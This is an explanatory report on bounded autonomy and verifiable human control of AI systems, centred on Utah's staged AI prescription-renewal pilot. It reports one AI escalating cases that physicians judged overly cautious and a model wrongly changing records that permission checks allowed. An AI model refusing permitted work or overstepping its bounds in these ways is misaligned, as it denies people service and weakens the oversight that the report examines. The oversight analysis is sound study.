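# Bounded autonomy and verifiable human control for AI in medicine, transport and finance

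## What bounded autonomy and verifiable human control mean

An infusion pump delivers a liquid drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. A nurse enters the rate and starts the pump, which then runs for hours without anyone approving each dose. The hospital can set a permitted range for each drug so that the pump rejects any entry outside it, and the nurse can stop the pump by hand. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) lists such pumps alongside aircraft flight guidance, which crews may use only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather. In both cases, the machine operates within strict limits while a person watches it.

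AI systems in medicine, road transport and finance now work under similar arrangements. *Bounded autonomy* concerns what keeps such a system within its limits. *Verifiable human control* exists when named people can set, narrow, stop or reverse what a system does, and an outsider can confirm that they can by test, record or proof.

### Bounded autonomy

A system has bounded autonomy when it acts without approval for each case, but only within declared limits enforced by something other than its own judgement.

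A list of permitted tasks and conditions defines what the system may do and where, such as which drugs it may handle, on which wards, and for patients of what weight. For automated vehicles, engineers call the corresponding list of roads, speeds and weather the *operational design domain*. A cap on effects, such as a maximum dose per hour or a maximum sum per payment, limits the scale of the system's actions, because a permitted task can still do great damage at the wrong scale. Tasks, conditions and caps together make up the system's *operating limits*.

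Enforcement has to come from outside the system's judgement. Instructing a language model to stay below a certain sum is not enough, because the model has to interpret the instruction and can misread it. Separate code that blocks payments above that sum does meet the requirement, as does a *runtime monitor*, a simpler component that checks actions while the system runs and can block or replace them. Finally, the designers have to define in advance what happens at the limit. The system may hand the case to a person, which is *escalation*, or it may enter a *safe state* on its own by stopping, refusing or reverting to a simpler controller. Which state is safe depends on the work. For example, stopping a drug pump can protect a patient from an overdose, but it can also harm a patient who needs the drug to keep her blood pressure up.

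*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in finance (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software), describes bounded autonomy in terms of sets. D is everything an agent can do. A first filter, C, removes whatever the rules forbid outright, leaving the permitted set D′ = C(D). A second filter, A, removes whatever the agent has no authority to do in its present role and at the present level of risk. The agent may carry out the remaining actions, A(D′), on its own. Actions in D′ but outside A(D′) go to a person, and no one can authorise actions outside D′.

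Suppose an AI customer-service agent is technically able to pay any refund to any account. The rules forbid refunds to anyone except the original payer, and the agent's authority ends at 200 euros. It can refund 150 euros to the payer without approval, but it must pass a claim for 500 euros to a member of staff. It may not send money to a third party even if the member of staff agrees. Under the proposal, a clean record is never enough to widen an agent's authority. A person has to approve the change, and the approval must be documented, with a time limit and a way to undo the change.

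Experiments on how well such a scheme works in practice are still small. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets a user's request and proposes an action, while the business application checks the proposal against a fixed specification and carries it out. In 25 trials covering seven kinds of failure, the full system completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe action. With safety layers selectively switched off, the model completed only 17, partly because it no longer received the precise error messages that had helped it correct its requests.

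That result only seems to contradict the point in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that narrowing an agent's scope makes it easier to control but less useful. Allowing fewer tasks reduces usefulness, whereas checking the tasks that are still allowed may increase it. Twenty-five trials by the system's own designers cannot establish a failure rate, but they do show that permission checks can miss a serious kind of error. Without the added layers, the model twice changed the wrong record, and the application's own permission checks allowed it because the user had the right to change that record and the request was well formed. Only a step that made the user confirm which record they meant could have caught the error. Operating limits block forbidden actions, but a system still needs people with some power over it to judge whether a permitted action is the right one.

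Neither "bounded autonomy" nor "verifiable human control" has an agreed definition. *Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024), a chapter on military systems, derives the first term from Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality*, the idea that people reason with simplified models of the world because their memory and attention are small compared with its complexity. Schraagen argues that a machine's capacity for autonomy is likewise small compared with the variety of environments it may encounter. People therefore set the tasks, conditions and constraints, and the machine acts on its own only within them. His examples include the Goalkeeper naval gun, a 1970s design that uses no AI. Operators set limits for the speed and angle of an incoming object, and the gun fires at any object within those limits, including a friendly craft.

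Engineering papers from 2026 use "bounded autonomy" to name a mechanism. In *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026), it is a layer of fixed rules around a trained model. Each test task is labelled to show whether the agent should escalate, so an evaluator can count the cases it should have escalated but did not. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats bounded autonomy as a governance principle for power grids, water supply and similar infrastructure, under which more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a similar idea from the weapons literature, "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines a system to an operational box.

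The range of definitions matters to anyone who has to judge a claim that a product has bounded autonomy. In Schraagen's sense, the claim is true of every autonomous machine now in service, so no test could refute it. The engineers' narrower sense is the useful one for regulated work because it refers to a mechanism that an inspector can ask to see.

### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood separate them, drawing on the literature on company boards, where control means the capacity to start, limit or end an action and oversight means watching what others do. In their scheme, control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or during a system's operation. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people incentives to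 avoid more.

Timing alone does not always distinguish oversight from control. When a company hires people to look for weaknesses by attacking its system before release, Manheim and Homewood count the exercise as oversight, because finding a weakness prevents nothing until someone adds a control. They also describe a factory line with an inspector at the end, which management can treat either as an automated process with oversight attached or as a single process that includes a human control. They ask only that the description make clear what the inspector is there to achieve.

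Control requires either limits fully specified in advance or a person who can judge in real time. A fuel-injection system runs too fast for anyone to watch, so its designers must set all its limits beforehand. Oversight after the fact works only if people can detect failures and, when the aim is repair, undo the harm. The next day, a bank can sometimes still reverse a fraudulent payment, but a hospital cannot reverse an overdose.

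Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. This report uses *simple supervision* more narrowly, to mean that a person watches a system or signs off its output, but nobody has tested whether that person can change the outcome. *Oversight* means watching, reviewing or auditing a system, with or without the power to act on it at the time.

### In, on and out of the loop

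The common terms for human involvement refer to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a *human in the loop*, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by default and a person can step in. With a *human out of the loop*, the system runs without routine human participation.

Writers use these phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" can mean either an annotator who labels examples for a learning system or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose replacing the spatial image of a loop with a causal test, which asks what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can take effect, they compare the person's role to a gate. If the decision takes effect anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it, the role resembles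 a switch.

The test shows a sharp difference that older scales of automation miss. On one well-known scale, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. An inattentive person therefore stops the work at level 5 but lets everything through at level 6, even though the step between them looks like a small increase in machine authority.

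Baum and Laux subdivide the on-the-loop role by when the person can intervene. Several examples below come from their discussion of a single automated car, whose driver can hold different roles for different functions at once.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What the person can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The action does not happen | This action | A driver confirms each lane change |
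| On the loop, in real time | The action goes ahead | This action | A driver overrides the car's choice of route |
| On the loop, afterwards | The action stands | Later actions | A reviewer reads a week's logs and adjusts the settings |
| On the loop, in advance | The action goes ahead within set bounds | The range of possible actions | A person sets how sensitive the emergency brake is |
| Out of the loop | The action goes ahead | Nothing while the system runs | Software balances an electricity grid within milliseconds |

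The last two rows overlap. Sharma and Pursiainen class the grid software as out of the loop, although it works within safety constraints that people set. If those people inspect its behaviour and revise the constraints, Baum and Laux would call the same arrangement anticipatory control. So one learns little from the label "out of the loop" without knowing who set the limits and whether they can still change them. Bounded autonomy relies heavily on anticipatory control.

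A person's causal position also doesn't determine how well they oversee the system. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without reading, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux describe the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires as a demanding form of the on-the-loop role. The person must have the preparation and the means to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

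Human control also depends on independent judgement. In one example, a clinician oversees an early-warning system in intensive care, and after long use, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger has come to match the system's predictions. The clinician still has full power to override the system but may have lost some of the ability to notice when to do so. A related and better-known problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, despite other evidence.

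### Meaningful human control

The most developed theory of what human control requires grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase *meaningful human control* to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the non-governmental organisation Article 36. Diplomats at the United Nations began using the phrase the next year without agreeing on what it meant.

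Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave meaningful human control a philosophical basis. They began by observing that a person can be present in a process without controlling it. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on helps cause the result but makes no informed choice about it. They adopted the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They then extended "the process" to include machines and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

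The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the reasons or facts were different, the system's behaviour would have to differ to match. One example of failure is an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow rather than the animal. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, but testing it on more photographs of the same kind would never have revealed the fault.

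The *tracing* condition requires at least one person in the system's design or use who understands what it can do and also accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It works like responsibility for drunk driving, where a driver who was in no state to choose at the moment of the crash is still responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier choice to drink. With machines, there can be no person who meets the condition. For example, programmers may know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Although everyone means well, no one person meets both requirements, so by this account the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

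Neither condition requires a person to be at the controls when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful control if planners gave it separate lanes. In the terms used above, this example supports using operating limits as a means of human control. Control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has enough control over it to be guilty.

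Both conditions are hard to measure. Tracking covers an open-ended range of situations, and any test samples only a few of them. It also comes in degrees, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) makes explicit, so someone has to decide how much is enough and whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answer varies with context and with the norms in force, so two assessors could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it passes. Tracing depends on what particular people understand and feel responsible for, which cannot be learned by inspecting the machine.

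Calvert describes earlier work with colleagues that scores how far each person connected with an automated vehicle can exert meaningful control. Such a score makes designs comparable, but its reliability depends on how well each person is assessed. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing in 17 of its records and tracking in 12, and no consistent picture of which conditions are essential. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes meaningful human control as still vague and contested in law.

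### What makes control verifiable

A more modest standard than meaningful control in the full philosophical sense is to require evidence of control that someone other than the operator can check. Tests, records and proofs can provide such evidence. A company's statement that a person oversees its system does not, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two extremes in testing human oversight: checklists and experiments. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that staff have had training on automation bias. This costs little but can certify an arrangement that does not work. In an experiment, the people who will do the job monitor the system for a set period while researchers count how often they detect faulty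 outputs, intervene when they should and correct errors accurately. This measures how well they oversee the system, but it needs specialists, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiment after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and adding experiments where its results are unclear.

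Records of human review are easier to collect than test results but harder to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* lists the useful ones: how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, their reasons, how long they take, and whether they have the authority to decide freely. A high correction rate does not by itself show good oversight. A rate near zero is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. Records therefore need to be combined with tests that plant known errors among the cases to see whether the reviewer catches them.

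Proof is possible mainly for limits written in code. Sohail and Haider report that their permission filter and the separation between customers' workspaces blocked every attempt to violate them. They argue that this holds whatever the model produces, because the code allows no other path. An outsider can check that argument line by line. But it covers only what the specification mentions, and the two wrongly changed records fell outside the ordinary permission rules.

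Someone independent must see all this evidence. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a template for recording who oversees what, and how, in a form that auditors and regulators can assess. Manheim and Homewood argue that without public or externally reviewed documentation, outsiders cannot tell real control from a show put on for reassurance. They also suggest multiplying the coverage, detection and remediation rates as a rough measure. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers see 90 per cent of a system's failures, recognise 80 per cent of those and correct half of the ones they recognise. They then correct 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, or 36 per cent of all failures, although each rate might look respectable on its own.

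### The time condition

A person can have the authority, the knowledge and a working stop button, and still be too late. Manheim and Homewood name this mismatch of speeds as a way in which control fails: harm arrives before people have had time to understand and react. Written out in steps, the condition for stopping harm in time is

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) + t(effect) < t(harm),

with every time measured in sequence from the moment the fault begins. The last term on the left is the delay between a person's action and its result.

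In the infusion pump example, with invented numbers, a fault makes the pump deliver a drug at ten times the intended rate, which harms the patient after 360 seconds. A nurse notices the alarm after 90 seconds, takes 120 to work out what is wrong and 30 to reach the pump and press stop, and the flow ceases 5 seconds later. The total is 245 seconds, which leaves 115 to spare. At night the same nurse covers two wards and notices the alarm only after 240 seconds. The total rises to 395 seconds, and the patient is harmed even though the alarm and button worked and the nurse responded correctly. If one fault in ten happens on such a night, one in ten injures a patient, even though the average response time is within the limit.

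The hospital could hire a second nurse, or it could lengthen the time before harm occurs by limiting the drug's flow. Suppose harm depends on the total excess of the drug, ignoring what the body clears. At ten times the intended rate, the excess builds up at nine times the intended rate and reaches the harmful amount in 6 minutes. A separate limiter that holds the flow to twice the intended rate cuts the rate of excess to a ninth, so the same amount takes 54 minutes to build up. Even the slow response of 395 seconds would then come well before the harm. A cap on effects therefore limits damage and gives people time to intervene.

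For some systems, no such change is enough. The emergency brake in Baum and Laux's example acts too fast for a driver to correct it, so the driver can influence it only by adjusting its settings beforehand. In other cases, the obstacle is the time needed to understand what the system is doing. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that alter code in complex software. Often even the developers do not know what a change will affect, so a person watching the changes has enough time to stop them but cannot tell when to do so.

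## Prescription renewals in Utah: physician review withdrawn in stages

Someone who takes the same blood-pressure tablet for years needs a new authorisation every few months. The request is rarely urgent, so a physician usually has time to read it before the pharmacy dispenses the tablets. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing whether an AI system can authorise these renewals instead. Physicians first approve every renewal, then check renewals after the system has issued them, and finally check only a sample. Each step reduces human control, so the state has to decide how good the evidence must be before it allows the next one.

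### What the agreement allows

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, founded in 2024, can relax such a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out Doctronic's terms. The Office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. For 12 months, the Division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed prescribing as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. The Office can end the arrangement at any time for any reason, and patients keep their right to sue.

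The system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed it and it appears on an attached list of 192 entries. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. The list includes ibuprofen, vitamin D, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The agreement excludes controlled substances, and the company chose to exclude injectable drugs too, its co-founder told the trade publication Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since removed two entries, a headache remedy containing the barbiturate butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

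A patient first opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient. If either step fails, it rejects the request. Otherwise, it queries Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If the network holds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician.

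Next, a chatbot asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, whether the patient has had side effects or new illnesses, and whether any laboratory tests are overdue. It also asks about allergies and every other drug or supplement the patient takes. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's physicians. Patients can ask for a human reviewer at any point.

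The agreement also requires the system to escalate a case automatically when the information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine, or when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", for which the agreement gives no values. These triggers limit the system to different degrees, because ordinary code can compare two recorded doses or look up a drug on a list, but the system itself must judge whether a patient's answer points to a complication. As an additional safeguard, the company uses a second language model to review the conversations, but its judgement is fallible in the same way.

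The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

### The stages of review

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review each one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

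The physician therefore moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, reviewing renewals after they are made. Late review can still help, since a physician who finds a mistake can telephone a patient who has most of a 90-day supply left. But the agreement sets no deadline for that review, and a dangerous drug interaction can cause harm within days. *Fierce Healthcare* says only 10 per cent of cases are checked in the second phase, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

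The state has also changed how it counts the first 250. Under the revised rule, each group of medicines advances separately once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a count by class when the pilot began, but the signed agreement counted 250 patients in all. Under that original count, the pilot could have advanced based almost entirely on common, low-risk drugs, since 250 cases spread over 192 entries average only 1.3 per entry.

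If the new groups match the nine classes on the medicine list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances. A group can still include medicines with very different risks. The blood thinner class, for instance, contains low-dose aspirin alongside apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause severe bleeding.

The Doctronic agreement requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum. Under a later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they review before the pharmacy receives them, and on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random samples follow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published these figures in a comparison of the two pilots.

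Legion's scope is narrower, too. Its system renews maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants but may not handle benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must stop and pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. The system may fail to detect some of these conditions, since someone in early mania, for example, may simply report feeling better than ever. The key measure is therefore how many necessary escalations the system misses.

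### The first five months

In May 2026, the Office released results from Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated 28 per cent. Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 per cent. They considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

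For 100 patients who each make one request, the percentages work out as follows:

| System's decision | Physician's view | Patients per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 72 × 0.91 = 65.5 |
| Renew | More information needed | 72 × 0.09 = 6.5 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 28 × 0.69 = 19.3 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 28 × 0.31 = 8.7 |

The system and the physician agree on about 85 patients in 100. The second row matters most for the later phases because, without prior review, six or seven patients in 100 would have received a renewal that a physician wanted to look into first. A request for more information does not mean that the renewal was dangerous. In its status report after three months, the Office said that no disagreement had ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk", a grading based on analyses that Doctronic supplied.

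*Fierce Healthcare* also reports a more favourable figure: at least one of two physicians found 97 per cent of recommended renewals appropriate. For about two patients in 100, neither physician would have renewed on the information available. A second physician looked at a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned even 5 per cent of them, both physicians would have supported only about 86 per cent of the system's recommendations. Neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's first threshold.

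Neither *TechTarget* nor *Fierce Healthcare* gives the number of cases, though *Fierce Healthcare* calls the sample small. The precision of the disagreement rate depends heavily on that number. If physicians questioned nine of 100 recommended renewals they reviewed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 4 to 16 per cent. If they questioned 90 of 1,000, it is about 7 to 11 per cent. The data also come from physicians who work for Doctronic, though the Office has begun an independent review.

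In July, the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) from the Hungarian news site Origo, which repeated the five-month percentages and gave no newer ones. The pilot's initial term ends in October 2026, and it can continue only if the Office makes a new decision.

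### What a threshold can establish

Legion's thresholds allow few disagreements, but a short run of cases gives limited evidence about the true rate of disagreement. Agreement in "more than 98 per cent" of 250 cases allows at most four disagreements, because five would give exactly 98 per cent. "More than 99 per cent" of 1,000 cases allows at most nine.

To see what such a result rules out, let *k* be the number of disagreements in *n* cases. The exact one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the rate *p* at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

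Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

If no patient is harmed, *k* is zero and the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and typical of future cases.

| Cases reviewed | Most disagreements allowed | Upper bound on true disagreement | Upper bound on harm if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
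| 250 | 4 | 3.6% | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.6% | 0.3%, or 1 in 334 |

A system that only just passes the first stage could thus have a true disagreement rate well above 2 per cent. A system with a true rate of 3 per cent would pass about one time in eight. The first stage would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 2 per cent only if physicians disagreed with no more than one of the 250 cases. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent in the second stage would require no more than four disagreements in 1,000 cases.

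The last column matters more for patients. A thousand renewals without harm cannot rule out serious harm in one renewal out of 400, which would injure 250 patients a year at 100,000 renewals a year. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without harm, confirmed by following up with the patients. The decision to withdraw physician review depends on how safe the system is alone. The absence of harm in the first phase is even weaker evidence of that, because physicians could stop the system's mistakes before they reached patients.

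Rare drugs are harder to assess. If only five of the 250 reviewed renewals in a group are for one medicine and all five go well, the same formula gives an upper bound of 45 per cent for that medicine. Reviewers could check extra renewals of the riskiest drugs, or the Office could hold those drugs back until enough of their renewals have been reviewed.

Sampling in the final phase will not quickly make up for too few reviews in the earlier phases. If a system issues 1,000 renewals a month and five are unsafe, a random 5 per cent sample misses all five in about 77 per cent of months (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A 10 per cent sample still misses all five in about 59 per cent of months. Samples of this size can show that a system has become much worse overall, but they are a poor way to find rare mistakes. Reviewing every renewal of a high-risk drug and a small share of the rest would find more of these mistakes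 for the same effort.

### Why agreement is not correctness

All these calculations take the physician's verdict as the standard. But in Utah, the physician reviews a renewal that the system has already recommended, using information it gathered. If the chatbot fails to ask about a symptom, or the patient misunderstands a question, the physician may see no problem in the record and approve the renewal. The system and the physician have then made the same mistake, which is counted as agreement. Seeing the recommendation first can also make the physician more likely to accept it, an effect known as automation bias.

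A made-up example shows how this distorts a threshold. Of 1,000 renewals that a system recommends, 30 are unsafe. Careful physicians who decide before they see the recommendation object to 24 of them and to none of the safe ones. Agreement is 97.6 per cent, so the system fails Legion's second test. Hurried physicians who see the recommendation first object to only six. Agreement rises to 99.4 per cent and the same system passes, so the state withdraws physician review sooner when that review is worse.

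Careful physicians also disagree with one another. If two physicians differ on 5 per cent of requests, a system that always decides as the first would will agree with the second only 95 per cent of the time. Doctronic's data suggest that such disagreement is common, since a second physician agreed with the system on about two-thirds of the renewals that one physician had questioned. A score above 99 per cent could therefore mean that the cases were very easy, or that the reviewers deferred to the system.

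It would be better to compare the system with a measured human baseline. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often human reviewers disagree with each other. Companies should also give the date of each phase change and the results that justified it. A fair comparison would require physicians to judge at least some cases without seeing the system's answer. Some patients would also need an independent interview, because physicians who read only the system's notes cannot see what the notes leave out.

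Doctronic's earlier evidence does not fill this gap. In its proposal to the state, the company cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed. In the pilot, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals.

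### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board holds that every renewal requires clinical reassessment, because a patient may need a different dose, may have developed side effects or may have started a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

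The Office and the Division refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said that several medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. Their main reason was that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care.

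That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger in April. It doesn't show whether the later phases will be safe, because those phases remove the review it depends on. The officials said the company would have to demonstrate consistent safety before each transition, but the agreement sets no numerical minimum, so the officials decide what counts as consistent.

The Board has since gained some influence. It set up a working group that meets regularly with the Office to discuss pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that another company, Nolla Health, met the Board before receiving approval to prescribe acne treatments, and that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. This is an improvement on the Doctronic arrangement, in which the company's own physicians produce the figures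 that determine whether it may proceed.

### Missing health records

The Board's clinical objection is partly about missing information. A dispensing record lists the medicines a patient has collected, but not kidney function, blood pressure or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that full health records permit better decisions, and that they matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

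The Office considered three policies: requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free video consultation before renewing, requiring it to recommend these steps and record why a patient declined, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It chose the second. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, a group that makes up 22 per cent of Utah's adults by one estimate. The Office also pointed out that ordinary practice often falls short of the ideal. Physicians approve batches of renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's permission.

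The comparison with ordinary practice is fair but, as the Office conceded, incomplete. A pharmacist sees the patient in person and may know their history, while a text conversation offers neither advantage. Two of the Office's other arguments are weaker. It relied again on physician review of every renewal, although the pilot is designed to end that review. It also said that the medicine list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet in the same memorandum it proposed that Doctronic hold current laboratory results before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test.

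These proposals for individual drugs are the most useful part of the memorandum. For the three blood thinners, the system would ask about bleeding, possible stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned operations, and any positive answer would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. Software can check a date or a missing laboratory result without interpreting anything, so these rules could still apply after routine review ends. The Office's list of contract changes includes removing flecainide, which the memorandum also proposed, but not the laboratory tests or the rule on health records.

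### Accountability and scope creep

Academic critics have focused on what happens as the pilot grows. Sara Gerke and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argue that monitoring treatment and reassessing patients are core medical work better suited to licensed professionals than to software. Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, cites their article in support of the Board and warns that human review will become occasional as the pilot advances. Utah responds that the system carries out a structured assessment at every renewal, which may be more than a busy practice does. That is plausible for the questions asked, but the five-month data cannot confirm it because nobody compared the patients with similar patients in ordinary care.

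Public Citizen also fears that supervision will turn into rubber-stamping. The data so far give some reason to doubt this, since physicians questioned 9 per cent of recommended renewals and overruled 31 per cent of the system's escalations. The data do not show whether physicians will stay as attentive after thousands of routine cases.

*TechTarget* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford, in a commentary for *JAMA Health Forum*, found it unclear who is responsible for an injury. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the Office called for removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. It now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or set aside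 their own funds to cover it.

This answers much of the concern about compensation, but professional discipline is less clear. The Office says that a licensed physician stands behind each prescription and that licensing standards for these professionals have not changed. But under the signed agreement, the Division will not enforce several professional conduct rules against clinicians merely because they are the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the system, if they had no direct contact with the patient. The prescriber would therefore be largely safe from the state regulator, though a patient could sue the company. Mello also worried that injured patients would struggle to get the records they need. The agreement requires the company to log every decision for review, but it exempts the system from a telehealth rule that would require it to give patients their medical records.

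A further dispute concerns federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and Mello and Gerke's group both argue that a system that carries out treatment is probably one. Utah replies that its waiver covers only state law and does not affect federal powers. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene, and that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

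Mello also warns of *scope creep*, in which a system is accepted for one narrow task and then changes or expands with less scrutiny than it first received. The agreement partly guards against this. Doctronic may not offer services outside its proposal, and any amendment needs written approval from the Office's director, who must consult the Division. But the proposal also provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings, and the agreement does not require the company to repeat the first 250 reviews after an update.

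Even a small adjustment to the system could invalidate the earlier figures. One of Doctronic's founders told *Fierce Healthcare* that the company can tune it to approve more of the requests it escalated too cautiously, which account for about nine in 100 patients in the five-month data. Another 19 in 100 were escalated correctly, and the tuned system may approve some of those too. Physicians would have to review the adjusted system to find out. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs, including diabetes medicines, once it has shown that the system is safe.

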